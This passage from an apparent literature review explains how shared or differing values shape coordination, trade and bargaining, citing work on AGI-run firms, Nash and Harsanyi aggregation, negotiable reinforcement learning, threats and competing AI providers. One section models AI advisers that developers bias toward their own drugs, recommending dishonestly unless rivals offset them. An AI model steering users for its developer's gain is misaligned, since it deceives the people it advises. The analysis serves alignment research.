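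In other versions, meeting at the Sears Tower paid player 1 $100 and player 2 slightly more, either $101 or $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building reversed the amounts. Players still had far more to gain from meeting than from getting their preferred building. Yet *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports that even tiny payoff differences made the famous name much less effective, and players often failed to choose the same building. The skyscraper payments were imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues also ran classroom games for real money. Players chose X or Y, and matching paid them $5 each in one version and $5 and $6 in another.

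The failures varied with the size of the payoff difference in a way that suggested "level-k" thinking, in which a player imagines a simpler opponent and chooses the best reply. Suppose each player thinks there is a 51% chance that the other will go to the building that pays the other more. With payoffs of $100 and $101, going to the other's favourite is worth $51 on average and going to one's own is worth $49.49, so each player goes to the other's favourite and they miss each other. With $100 and $110, going to one's own favourite is worth $53.90, so each player does that and they miss each other again. Real groups include people who reason in different ways, so they would match some of the time.

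These players differ only because each wants the money personally. If both cared about their combined winnings, then in the version with the ten-dollar difference each building would be worth $210, and they could use the landmark as before. The experiment is good evidence that small conflicts can disrupt a convention, although the unequal payments may cause part of the effect by giving players something else to think about.

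### Wei Dai's argument about the size of firms

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai uses the costs of conflicting values to predict what would happen to firms after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Large firms have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output and offering services that become more useful as more people join them. Monopolies that merge can also stop charging each other more than their goods cost to make.

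Suppose one firm has a monopoly on flour, which costs 2 a sack to make, and another has a monopoly on bread and needs one sack per batch. At a price of $p$, customers buy $10 - p$ batches. If each firm maximises its own profit, the miller charges 6, the baker charges 8 and sells two batches, and the firms earn 12 between them. If they merge and the baker gets flour at cost, the most profitable price for bread is 6. The merged firm sells four batches and earns 16, and customers pay less per batch.

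Firms nevertheless stop growing at some size. Dai argues that this is because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, until they cancel the gains from growth. Many of these costs come from differences in values. Managers monitor workers, auditors check managers, and everyone spends effort on looking loyal or competent. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the firm would avoid nearly all such costs and could grow much larger. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. A country that put its productive resources under one AGI might then outcompete countries that refused. More generally, groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed values.

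This works only if the copies want the same outcome. Skalse's two copies each want resources for themselves, so they would still need contracts and auditors. Dai avoids this problem by having all the AGIs serve the same person or a small, close-knit group. Rival firms don't share values in this sense either, because each wants to maximise its own profit, so the miller and baker would go on charging each other too much.

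Keeping values uniform may also mean losing some skill. Dai notes this trade-off for organisations made of emulated human brains, which Carl Shulman had discussed earlier. If such an organisation assigned each task to the emulation that was best at it, its workers would have different values. It could avoid this by copying one emulation, but the copies would be less skilled at some tasks. Dai thinks copies of an AGI could probably specialise without their values drifting apart.

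### Shah's response

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument quite compelling for human-level AGI that tries to do what its overseer intends, but objected that different parts of a firm would still know different things. Dai replied that economists usually use "asymmetric information" more narrowly, to mean that people with different values often can't just ask each other for the truth.

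Dai's example was a monopolist who doesn't know what each buyer would pay. Suppose a good costs 2 to make and three buyers value it at 10, 7 and 4. The best single price is 7, which earns a profit of 10. The third buyer goes without, although selling to them would create a gain of 2. If the seller instead promised to charge each buyer a penny less than the value they claimed, all three would understate it. Copies of one AGI would have no reason to lie about this, so they could make every worthwhile trade. They would still have to move information around, but Dai thought this was a much smaller burden.

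Shah was not sure, because in his experience of large companies he had no conflict with the company's aims, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take too much work even if they all wanted the same thing. Dai expects that most of what organisations spend goes on checking reports, as in the example of the two wardens, while Shah suspects that much of it goes on communication, which is the telephone in that example.

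Dai answered that a large firm could run its divisions almost like separate companies, an arrangement Dai took from Hanson. The head office would step in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them was worth the trouble. Shah worried that each division might become a monopoly in its own area, leaving the firm with no alternative if one of them was inefficient, though he wasn't confident of this. He ended up more convinced that conflicts between those who set tasks and those who carry them out are significantly more costly than the other problems. Dai kept some doubt too, because Hanson had said that perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination, and Dai had not found out why he thought so. (The language models that did worse in the cat-or-dog game when told that their partner was an identical copy suggest one reason.)

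Neither Shah nor Dai measured how much easier shared values would make coordination, so their exchange clarifies the argument but doesn't settle the size of the effect. They also disagreed about whether competition would force countries to centralise. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear, and thought the main danger was a government that used AGI to free itself from its people's control. He expected existing laws to keep companies from becoming that powerful. Dai replied that less efficient countries would lose resources and bargaining power even if they survived, and Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries to centralise. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

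### How a different group can improve coordination

Grout, Mitraille and Sonderegger (2015), in *The costs and benefits of coordinating with a different group*, found that mixing people with unrelated preferences can make their behaviour easier to coordinate. Their agents want to act on their own preferences but also want to match the people they meet, who are drawn at random from the population. Grout and colleagues give the example of managers who each have a preferred way of running a division but have to work with other divisions. The surprising result depends on how people change their behaviour when they enter a mixed group.

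A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose each manager sets one policy on how strictly to enforce deadlines, before learning which other manager he will work with. His taste is $\theta$, which is positive if he is stricter than average and negative if he is laxer. If he chooses $a$ and his partner chooses $a'$, his loss is

$$0.2(a - \theta)^2 + 0.8(a - a')^2$$

His best policy is therefore $0.2\theta$ plus 0.8 times the policy he expects from his partner. Within a group, tastes have a correlation of 0.5, so a strict manager expects his colleagues to be fairly strict too, with an average taste of $0.5\theta$. If every manager's policy is $k$ times his own taste, then $k = 0.2 + 0.4k$, so $k = 1/3$.

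Now suppose that half the managers come from another group, whose tastes have the same spread but are unrelated to those of the first. A manager can now infer less about his likely partner from his own taste, so he moves towards the middle. The equation becomes $k = 0.2 + 0.2k$, and $k$ falls to 1/4. With the variance of taste set to 1, the average squared gap between partners' tastes rises from 1 to 1.5, but the average squared gap between their policies falls from 0.111 to 0.094 because every manager chooses a more moderate policy.

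This happens only if the managers care a lot about matching. If the weight on matching were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the gap between policies would widen from 0.68 to 0.86. The example also assumes that nobody knows in advance which group is stricter. Although the managers coordinate better, their total loss rises slightly, from 0.178 to 0.188, because they have moved further from their own tastes. In the model that Grout and colleagues use, people may prefer the mixed environment, though they can expect others' behaviour to suit them less well on average.

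Results were also mixed when Gächter, Starmer, Thöni and colleagues (2021) compared socially close players with socially distant ones in games where their interests did not conflict. Depending on the game, closeness helped coordination, harmed it or made no difference. *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, by Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, models people who contribute to a joint project over time. In the model, a team made of two equally large groups can complete larger projects than a fully uniform team, and the groups sometimes take turns moving the project forward.

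Kets and Sandroni (2015), in *Challenging Conformity*, explain how a uniform group can coordinate too well on a worse option. In their model, all players want the same outcomes, but players from the same background are more likely to share a first impulse. Suppose two colleagues can each use an old method or a new one. They each get a payoff of 5 if both use the new method and 1 if both use the old. If they differ, the one using the new method gets −1 and the other gets 0.

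Suppose a player's impulse is to use the old method, and she thinks the other player has the same impulse with probability $Q$. If the other player follows her own impulse, the old method is worth $Q$ and the new one is worth $5(1-Q) - Q$, so the first player sticks with the old method whenever $Q$ is above 5/7. If $Q$ is 0.9 within a group, two members both use the old method 45% of the time. If $Q$ is 0.6 between groups, two people from different groups always use the new method, because neither is confident enough that the other will stick with the old one.

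If the methods were equally good, everyone would follow their impulse, and pairs from one group would match 90% of the time, compared with 60% for mixed pairs. Kets and Sandroni conclude that uniform teams are best when the main risk is a mismatch, and mixed teams are best when much better options are likely to appear. But the players in their model differ in their expectations, not their final values. A manager who wanted the benefit of a mixed team could therefore hire people from different backgrounds who all want the same thing.

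## The view that differing values make trade and compromise possible

A manager can hire people who want the same thing, but nobody can choose the values of their neighbours, rivals or foreign governments. When values differ, though, each party can trade something it cares about less for something it cares about more. *Arbitrage, Gains from Trade and Social Diversity* (1993), an economics paper, begins "We trade because we are different." On this view, differing values give agents a reason to deal with each other, and an agreement can lead them to follow a single policy even though they still want different things.

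### Stone for timber

Suppose two households each have 10 loads of stone and 10 of timber. The first values a load of stone at 3 and a load of timber at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Each household therefore values its stock at 40. If the first swaps all its timber for all the second's stone, each has 20 loads of the material it prefers, which it values at 60, so both gain without producing anything.

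If both households valued a load of stone at 3 and a load of timber at 1, any swap that helped one would leave the other worse off. People with the same tastes can still trade if they own different things. If each metre of wall takes one load of each material, a household with only 20 loads of stone and another with only 20 loads of timber can't build anything alone, but if they swap 10 loads for 10, each can build 10 metres.

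Differing values are better than rivalry over the same things, but worse than a common goal. The whole stock of 20 loads of each material is worth 80 to either household, so if they fought over it with even odds, each would expect 40. Rivals who both prefer stone can't both do better than that, while households with opposite tastes can each get 60. But if the two households shared a final value in the strict sense, such as getting the village school built, and stone was worth 3 for that purpose and timber 1, the whole stock would serve it and they would both get 80 without bargaining.

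### Ecologists and animal welfarists

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies this reasoning to groups that compete for power. He imagines two camps racing to build the first AGI, which will let the winner decide what happens to wild nature. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each camp values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected value is 50.

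They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add robot or simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that each camp might find this about 60% as good as victory. Each would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

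He describes the possible agreements with a curve. If the welfarists get $x$, the ecologists can get at most

$$y = 100 - \frac{x^2}{100}$$

The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the welfarists begin with the changes the ecologists mind least. The ecologists lose 19 points when the welfarists gain their last 10.

Some pairs of values leave no room for a deal like this. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another as many staples, and each values its product in proportion to the amount. The paperclip maker is indifferent between two thirds of the metal and a two-thirds chance of all of it. An agent whose utility grows with the square of its resources would rather fight than split them evenly, because half the resources give it only a quarter of the full value, while an even chance of everything is worth half. Tomasik thinks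 such agents are rare. Agents who are easily satisfied gain the most from a deal, since a small share gives them nearly all they want.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers such deals on a cosmic scale. If most people would be happy with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, a minority who wanted as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value only bliss could also share one society with people who value only wisdom, if its members were both blissful and wise. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains from deals between groups who always want more resources and don't discount distant ones, because each group probably has its own very specific best use for them.

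They add that similar values can leave less to trade than dissimilar ones. If one person wants everyone to worship one god and another wants everyone to worship a different god, they have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Both camps would prefer many different agreements to a fight, but they could still fight over which one to choose. These agreements range from one that gives the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75 to one that gives the welfarists about 71 and the ecologists 50.

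John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. Let $d_x$ and $d_y$ be what the two sides expect if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(x - d_x)(y - d_y)$$

He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement when another would be better for both sides. It treats both sides the same when their positions are identical. It picks the same agreement if either side rescales its utilities, since measuring $x$ in units a tenth the size multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change which agreement has the largest product. And its choice stays the same if an agreement it didn't pick becomes unavailable.

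With a fallback of 50 each, the product is greatest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. Tomasik calculates that if the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the best agreement gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, compared with the 20 and 80 they would expect from a fight. He concedes that giving the stronger side more conflicts with most people's ideas of fairness, but he sees no way around it. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which drops Nash's last condition and gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

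### Harsanyi's theorem

Once they have an agreement, agents with different values can act together as if they were a single optimising agent. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what that agent's values must look like. Suppose that the members of a group and the group itself all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: it prefers one option to another whenever every member does, and is indifferent whenever they all are. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members':

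$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

A group that scores each outcome by how well its worst-off member does can choose a plan that every member likes less than an alternative. Suppose a group has two members. Plan A is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second, plan B is the reverse, and plan C is worth 0.4 to each. Both members prefer a coin toss between A and B, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each, to plan C. But A and B both score 0 under the group's rule, so the coin toss also scores 0 and the group chooses C. If the group instead added the members' values with equal weights, the coin toss would score 1 and C would score 0.8, so the group would choose the coin toss.

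*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) explains why weighted sums also cover every policy that sensible bargainers could agree on. If the two sides can choose between policies at random, any policy that they can't improve on for both maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Nash's agreement between the evenly matched camps, for example, maximises roughly $0.55x + 0.45y$. The camps could bargain once, then give these weights to a manager or a machine that makes every later decision. They would then support the same policy while keeping their different final values.

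Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A policy that ignores one side entirely can also maximise a weighted sum, as Critch notes, but the ignored side would never accept it. Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If two people want one indivisible prize equally, a sum with equal weights is the same whether one of them is given the prize outright or they toss a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but the group can prefer it only if one of Harsanyi's conditions is dropped.

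### Two owners and a cake

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to share the same probabilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines what happens when people's probabilities differ. In its example, Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's sensors will show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

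They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 20 from an even split. If nobody could cut the cake, each would expect 90% of its value from this bet, compared with 50% from a coin toss.

A robot that maximised a sum with fixed weights would never do this. It would give Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight were below 1/3, split the cake if her weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above 2/3. The tint would matter only for breaking ties, and at least one owner would always expect 20 or less.

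Desai and colleagues prove that a policy that can't be improved on for both owners has to do two things. It judges what is good for each owner by that owner's own beliefs, and it changes the owners' weights as evidence comes in:

$$\text{weight of owner } j \;\propto\; w_j \times P_j(\text{what the robot has observed})$$

Here $w_j$ is the owner's starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability the owner gave to the observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. The update uses the same arithmetic as Bayes's rule, but it changes how much each owner's values count as well as how much the robot relies on each owner's beliefs.

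A small simulation tested the idea with one robot and two owners. The first owner wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail. When every move worked, the robot headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, a single failure reduced the first owner's weight to zero, and the robot went to goal 2.

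The bet depends on the owners having different priors. Critch assumes that each owner knows the other's probabilities and doesn't want to revise their own. If they had started from a common prior, they would already agree, by Aumann's theorem, and their weights would stay fixed.

### Mongin's objection

Alice and Bob agree about the robot only because they disagree about the cake. Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to think the choice is good. His example is a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Everyone in the country wants the bridge. Some expect it to sweep away their way of life, which they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. At least one group must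 be wrong about what the bridge will do.

Mongin argues that a policymaker needs reasons for a decision, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the policymaker may consider only the citizens' preferences and their reasons, and those reasons contradict each other, there is no reason to build the bridge or to reject it. The unanimity is "spurious", and the policymaker has to find some other basis for deciding.

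The cake bet has the same defect. If the probability of red is $p$, Alice's prospects are worth $30p$ and Bob's $30(1-p)$. Alice does better than the 20 from an even split only if $p$ is above 2/3, and Bob does only if $p$ is below 1/3, so no single belief makes the bet good for both. In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a similar test, which counts a trade as an improvement only if everyone wants it and at least one shared belief would make it good for everyone. The stone-for-timber swap passes because it doesn't depend on beliefs.

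Contradictory beliefs can also prevent a compromise. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. If the ecologists and the welfarists each thought they had a 70% chance of winning, both would expect 70 from a fight, and no point on Tomasik's curve gives both that much. Both camps will choose to fight once each puts its own chances above about 62%.

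Mongin also discusses a more general theorem, which shows that if people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, then under fairly mild conditions no observer who satisfies Savage's axioms can respect all of their unanimous preferences. The robot avoids this problem by breaking one of the axioms, since the value it places on Alice having the cake depends on the tint. It acts as though either Alice or Bob is right about both the facts and the values, an interpretation Critch himself calls "a bit unnatural".

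This seems a good objection to calling the bet an improvement for society. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Alice and Bob will agree on one policy. Each has a good reason to sign and doesn't need an observer's approval, although one of them will probably regret it.

### Cooperation without contact

Agents may be able to compromise without communicating. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each choose in private whether to give $2 to every other player or take $5 for themselves. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. A player gets $5 more by taking, whatever the others do.

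But if the players know that they think alike, a player who gives can expect more of the others to give too. Giving has the higher expected payoff if it raises the expected number of other givers by more than 2.5, which is about a 13-percentage-point increase in the probability that each of the other 19 gives. As in Newcomb's problem, this argument works for evidential agents but not for causal ones.

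Oesterheld extends this to agents who live too far apart ever to interact. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little of it remains. She can either achieve 1 more unit by her own values or create a flourishing society worth 100 to distant agents who care about other things. Elsewhere, an art lover may face the reverse choice, in a world with plenty of art and much suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. With these numbers, helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the other helps by more than one percentage point. Oesterheld argues that, to get the most from such cooperation, the agents should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, much as the members of Harsanyi's group do.

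This argument depends on several assumptions. The universe must be large enough to contain many such agents, and they must care about what happens in places they can't affect. They also need some idea of what the others value and a way to provide it that takes few resources. They must reason similarly despite wanting different things. Oesterheld thinks the argument matters little for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

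The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post, points out that the agents would differ in their resources, their knowledge and how common their values are, any of which could affect how they reason. For example, if someone with popular values adopts the rule "do whatever helps the most value systems" because it favours her own values, agents with rare values won't adopt it, and her choice is no evidence about theirs. The post, which describes itself as highly speculative, suggests that such asymmetries complicate cooperation but don't rule it out, and recommends simple rules of thumb over an exact formula. The centre's *Overview* of the subject lists work up to 2025 but says that the subject is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

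### Bluffing and cheating

The two households could easily find the best swap because each knew what the other wanted. Without that knowledge, ordinary trade can fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy.

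Suppose a seller and a buyer each value a cart of stone at somewhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each secretly writes down a price, and if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Both have a reason to misstate their value. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out, a seller who values the stone at 50 asks for 58.33 and a buyer who values it at 70 offers 55, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 60. Trade happens only if the buyer values the stone at least 25 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case, even though this one loses about 16% of the possible gains. Parties bargaining over a shared machine have similar incentives, and Critch notes that either might exaggerate how well they could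 do without an agreement.

They also have to keep their promises. If the first household takes the stone and keeps its timber, it ends up with 70 instead of 60. Suppose the chance to swap may come again each year, and a household that cheats never gets another deal. Cheating then gains 10 now and loses 20 in every later year that the chance comes, so a household does better by keeping its promise if the probability of another round is always above one in three. A camp that has won permanent control of everything has no next round to lose. Tomasik therefore thinks that compromises over AGI need some way to make the winner keep them, and calls this an urgent subject for research. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful, since superintelligent systems might be able to make unbreakable contracts.

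The cake bet is especially fragile because one owner knows she has lost by the time the robot acts on it. In the simulation, the losing owner's expected reward fell sharply once the robot turned away from her goal. Desai and colleagues warn that such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation.

### Threats

If Alice doesn't care about something that Bob values, she may be able to help or hurt him while giving up little that she values herself. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who doesn't mind animals suffering and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless a person who does mind hands over resources.

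A threat can cancel one side's gains from compromise even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the ecologists find a way to commit themselves to breeding suffering animals if talks fail. This would reduce the welfarists' fallback from 50 to 20, and the expense would reduce the ecologists' from 50 to 45. Nash's solution on Tomasik's curve now gives the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75, so the welfarists do no better than if they had fought before the threat existed.

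If agents sometimes carry out threats, the losses could be much greater. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose that, by someone's values, a unit of resources can do 50 times as much harm as good. Spending 2% of all resources on carrying out threats would then cancel all the good that the other 98% could do. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

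Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because publishing it could prompt people to make threats. They give no estimate of how common threats would be. They would expect trade to bring about a nearly ideal future on many moral views if threats were reliably prevented, though not on views on which more resources are always better. A law might prevent threats, but they doubt that everyone would accept one, since agents who benefit from making threats would have to agree to stop.

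## The view that differing values improve information, search and commitment

A person can benefit from others having different values even without making a deal with them. A household that relies on one biased engineer learns little, but it could learn more by also consulting an engineer with the opposite bias, as a court hears a lawyer for each side. Similar arguments apply to learning from neighbours, dividing up research and bargaining.

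### Paying two advocates

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two opposed investigators can cost less than one impartial one. Looking for evidence takes effort, and it is often easier to tie investigators' pay to the final decision than to how thoroughly they looked.

Suppose a council has to decide whether to raise a river bank, lower it or leave it alone. An investigator can run one search for evidence in favour of raising it and another for evidence in favour of lowering it. Each search takes 6 units of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the council raises or lowers the bank accordingly. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the council leaves the bank alone, as it would with no evidence.

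If the council hires one investigator, it can offer him a bonus whenever the bank changes. One search gives him a 40% chance of the bonus. A second search raises this only to 48%, because a second success would cancel the first. The bonus must therefore be 75 to make the extra 8 percentage points worth an effort of 6, and the council expects to pay 36.

The council could instead hire two advocates, and promise one a bonus if it raises the bank and the other a bonus if it lowers it. Each wins when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time, and he has no chance of winning if he doesn't search. A bonus of 25 is now enough, and the council expects to pay 12 in total, which is exactly what the two searches cost. In general, if each search costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$, the smallest bonuses that work are

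$$\text{one investigator: } \frac{K}{x(1-2x)} \qquad \text{each advocate: } \frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

When $x$ is 1/2 or more, no bonus will get one investigator to do both searches. At 1/2, for example, he has a 50% chance of the bonus whether he searches once or twice.

The advocates also have less scope to hide evidence. A lone investigator who finds both pieces of evidence gets nothing unless he conceals one. With two advocates, each has a reason to produce the piece the other would like to conceal.

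The argument holds only if the council can't pay for evidence directly. If it could pay 15 for each piece, one impartial investigator would do both searches for the same expected total of 12. The advocates also don't need different views about rivers. Both want money for themselves, and the council's contracts put them in conflict over the bank.

Real differences of opinion about the bank can reduce the cost further. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also considers contracts based on the information an expert provides, finds that partisan experts are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially in a system of advocates. In the example, an advocate who already values a raised bank at 10 needs a bonus of 15 instead of 25.

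### The doctor and the drug companies

Unlike the council, which can choose its advocates' goals, someone who uses an AI system usually can't choose its developer's goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competition between developers with the wrong goals can still give a user good advice. Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers each want her to prescribe a particular company's drugs.

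Suppose drug A is right for half of a doctor's patients and drug B for the other half, but she can't tell which patients need which. Company A makes drug A and company B makes drug B, and each offers an AI model that can identify the right drug for each patient. The doctor values the right drug at 1 and the wrong one at 0. Each company shares this value but gains a further 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug. If only company A's model were available, it would recommend drug A for everyone, and the doctor would be right half the time, the same as if she guessed.

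Now suppose she tests both models and uses whichever makes her right more often. Company A might offer a model that recommends drug A to every patient who needs it and to a fifth of those who need drug B. If the doctor used this model, she would be right 90% of the time and prescribe drug B to 40% of patients, so company B would gain $0.9 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.7$ per patient. But if company B offered a completely honest model, she would use that instead, and company B would gain $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. So there is no equilibrium in which she uses company A's model.

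No other dishonest model can survive either. Let $v$ be the proportion of patients who get the right drug and $r$ the proportion who get drug A. If neither company would gain by offering an honest model, then

$$v + 2r \ge 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v + 2(1-r) \ge 2$$

Adding these gives $2v + 2 \ge 4$, so $v$ must be 1. Any dishonesty that helps one company hurts the other, which can always win the doctor back by telling the truth.

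This works because the companies' biases cancel out. If we average their utility functions, we get the doctor's own utility function plus 1, whichever drug she prescribes, and adding a constant doesn't affect a decision. Collina and colleagues generalise this to any number of providers and allow the biases to cancel out only approximately. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from taking action $a$ in state $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be provider $i$'s utility, all on scales from 0 to 1. Their condition is that there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ for which

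$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted mix of the providers' values comes within $\varepsilon$ of the user's values everywhere, even if every individual provider is far away.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Let $V^*$ be the expected utility that the user would get from a provider that shared her values exactly, and let $V$ be what she gets in equilibrium. If $V$ is below $V^*$, any provider could win her over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so the weighted mix of their utilities must be at least as high in equilibrium as it would be after such a switch. The mix differs from the user's utility by at most $\varepsilon$ in each case (apart from the constant), so

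$$V + \varepsilon \ge V^* - \varepsilon$$

and the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$. She doesn't need to know the weights, or even which provider is biased in which direction. She only has to work out which model serves her best.

Collina and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition, the same bound holds when the user consults all the models together instead of choosing one. The condition is met if a perfectly aligned model could tell her exactly which action is best for her.

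### When competition fails to help

Biases can't cancel out if all the providers share them. Suppose 60% of the doctor's patients need a drug and the others need only rest. Both companies gain 1 when she treats a patient correctly and another 2 whenever she prescribes a drug. If both models always recommend a drug, the doctor is right 60% of the time and each company gains $0.6 + 2 = 2.6$ per patient. If one company offered an honest model, the doctor would use it, but that company would then gain only $1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 2.2$. Neither company has a reason to be honest, and adding more companies with the same bias wouldn't change this. Every weighted mix of the companies' values has the same bias.

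Providers with opposed interests may also fail to help if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who values a correct verdict at 2 and an incorrect one at 1. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth, and each decides in advance what to reveal. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but each gains twice as much when that verdict is correct. The two lawyers' utilities therefore add up to the judge's.

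If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. Half of the defendants he calls innocent are innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit, since she acquits when the two verdicts seem equally good. Her expected utility is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. But if the prosecutor takes account of the defence lawyer's strategy, he does better by revealing the whole truth, which raises his expected utility from 2/3 to 4/3 and the judge's from 5/3 to 2.

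### Testing whether the biases cancel out

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise without any design if developers all aim at the user's values and miss in different directions. If the misses are independent and average out to zero, then equal weights satisfy the condition with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of providers exceeds

$$\frac{\ln(2\,|A|\,|Y|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

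where $|A|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With ten of each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires 415 providers. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula is a worst-case bound and the best weights are rarely equal. But developers who train on similar data will probably make some of the same mistakes, and those don't average out however many developers there are.

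To test how closely a mix can match a user's values, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense would, and treated these scores as the user's values. They had a related model rephrase the instruction in 100 ways, and treated each version as a separate provider. The best weighted mix of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single version. When they repeated the test with film ratings, using real viewers' average ratings as the user's values, the reduction was 71% if the weights had to sum to 1 and 75% if they didn't.

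The weights mattered, since a simple average of the film raters did worse than the best single rater. Most versions contributed nothing to the best mixes, which used about 18 of the 100 versions for the moral scenarios and 26 for the films when the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Starting from six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the scenarios, gave similar results.

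The film test is more informative than the moral one because the moral test used the same model to play both the user and the providers, so any bias in the model would appear on both sides and go unnoticed. A third test compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with real people's answers. Again, the best mix of models came closer to people's answers than the best single model did. But all three tests measure average error, while the condition limits the error for every action and state. A mix could do well on average and still be badly wrong about the few decisions where all the models share a bias.

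Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for some small games in which a user chooses among up to six providers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases she gained significantly when a second provider joined the first. These games follow the theory's assumptions, so they don't test whether real companies would behave this way. The researchers call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that the companies reach an equilibrium that is hard even to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from all the models' output.

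### One public model for everyone

A provider whose model serves many people may want some of them to do well and others to do badly. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that competition can then fail if each provider must offer everyone the same model.

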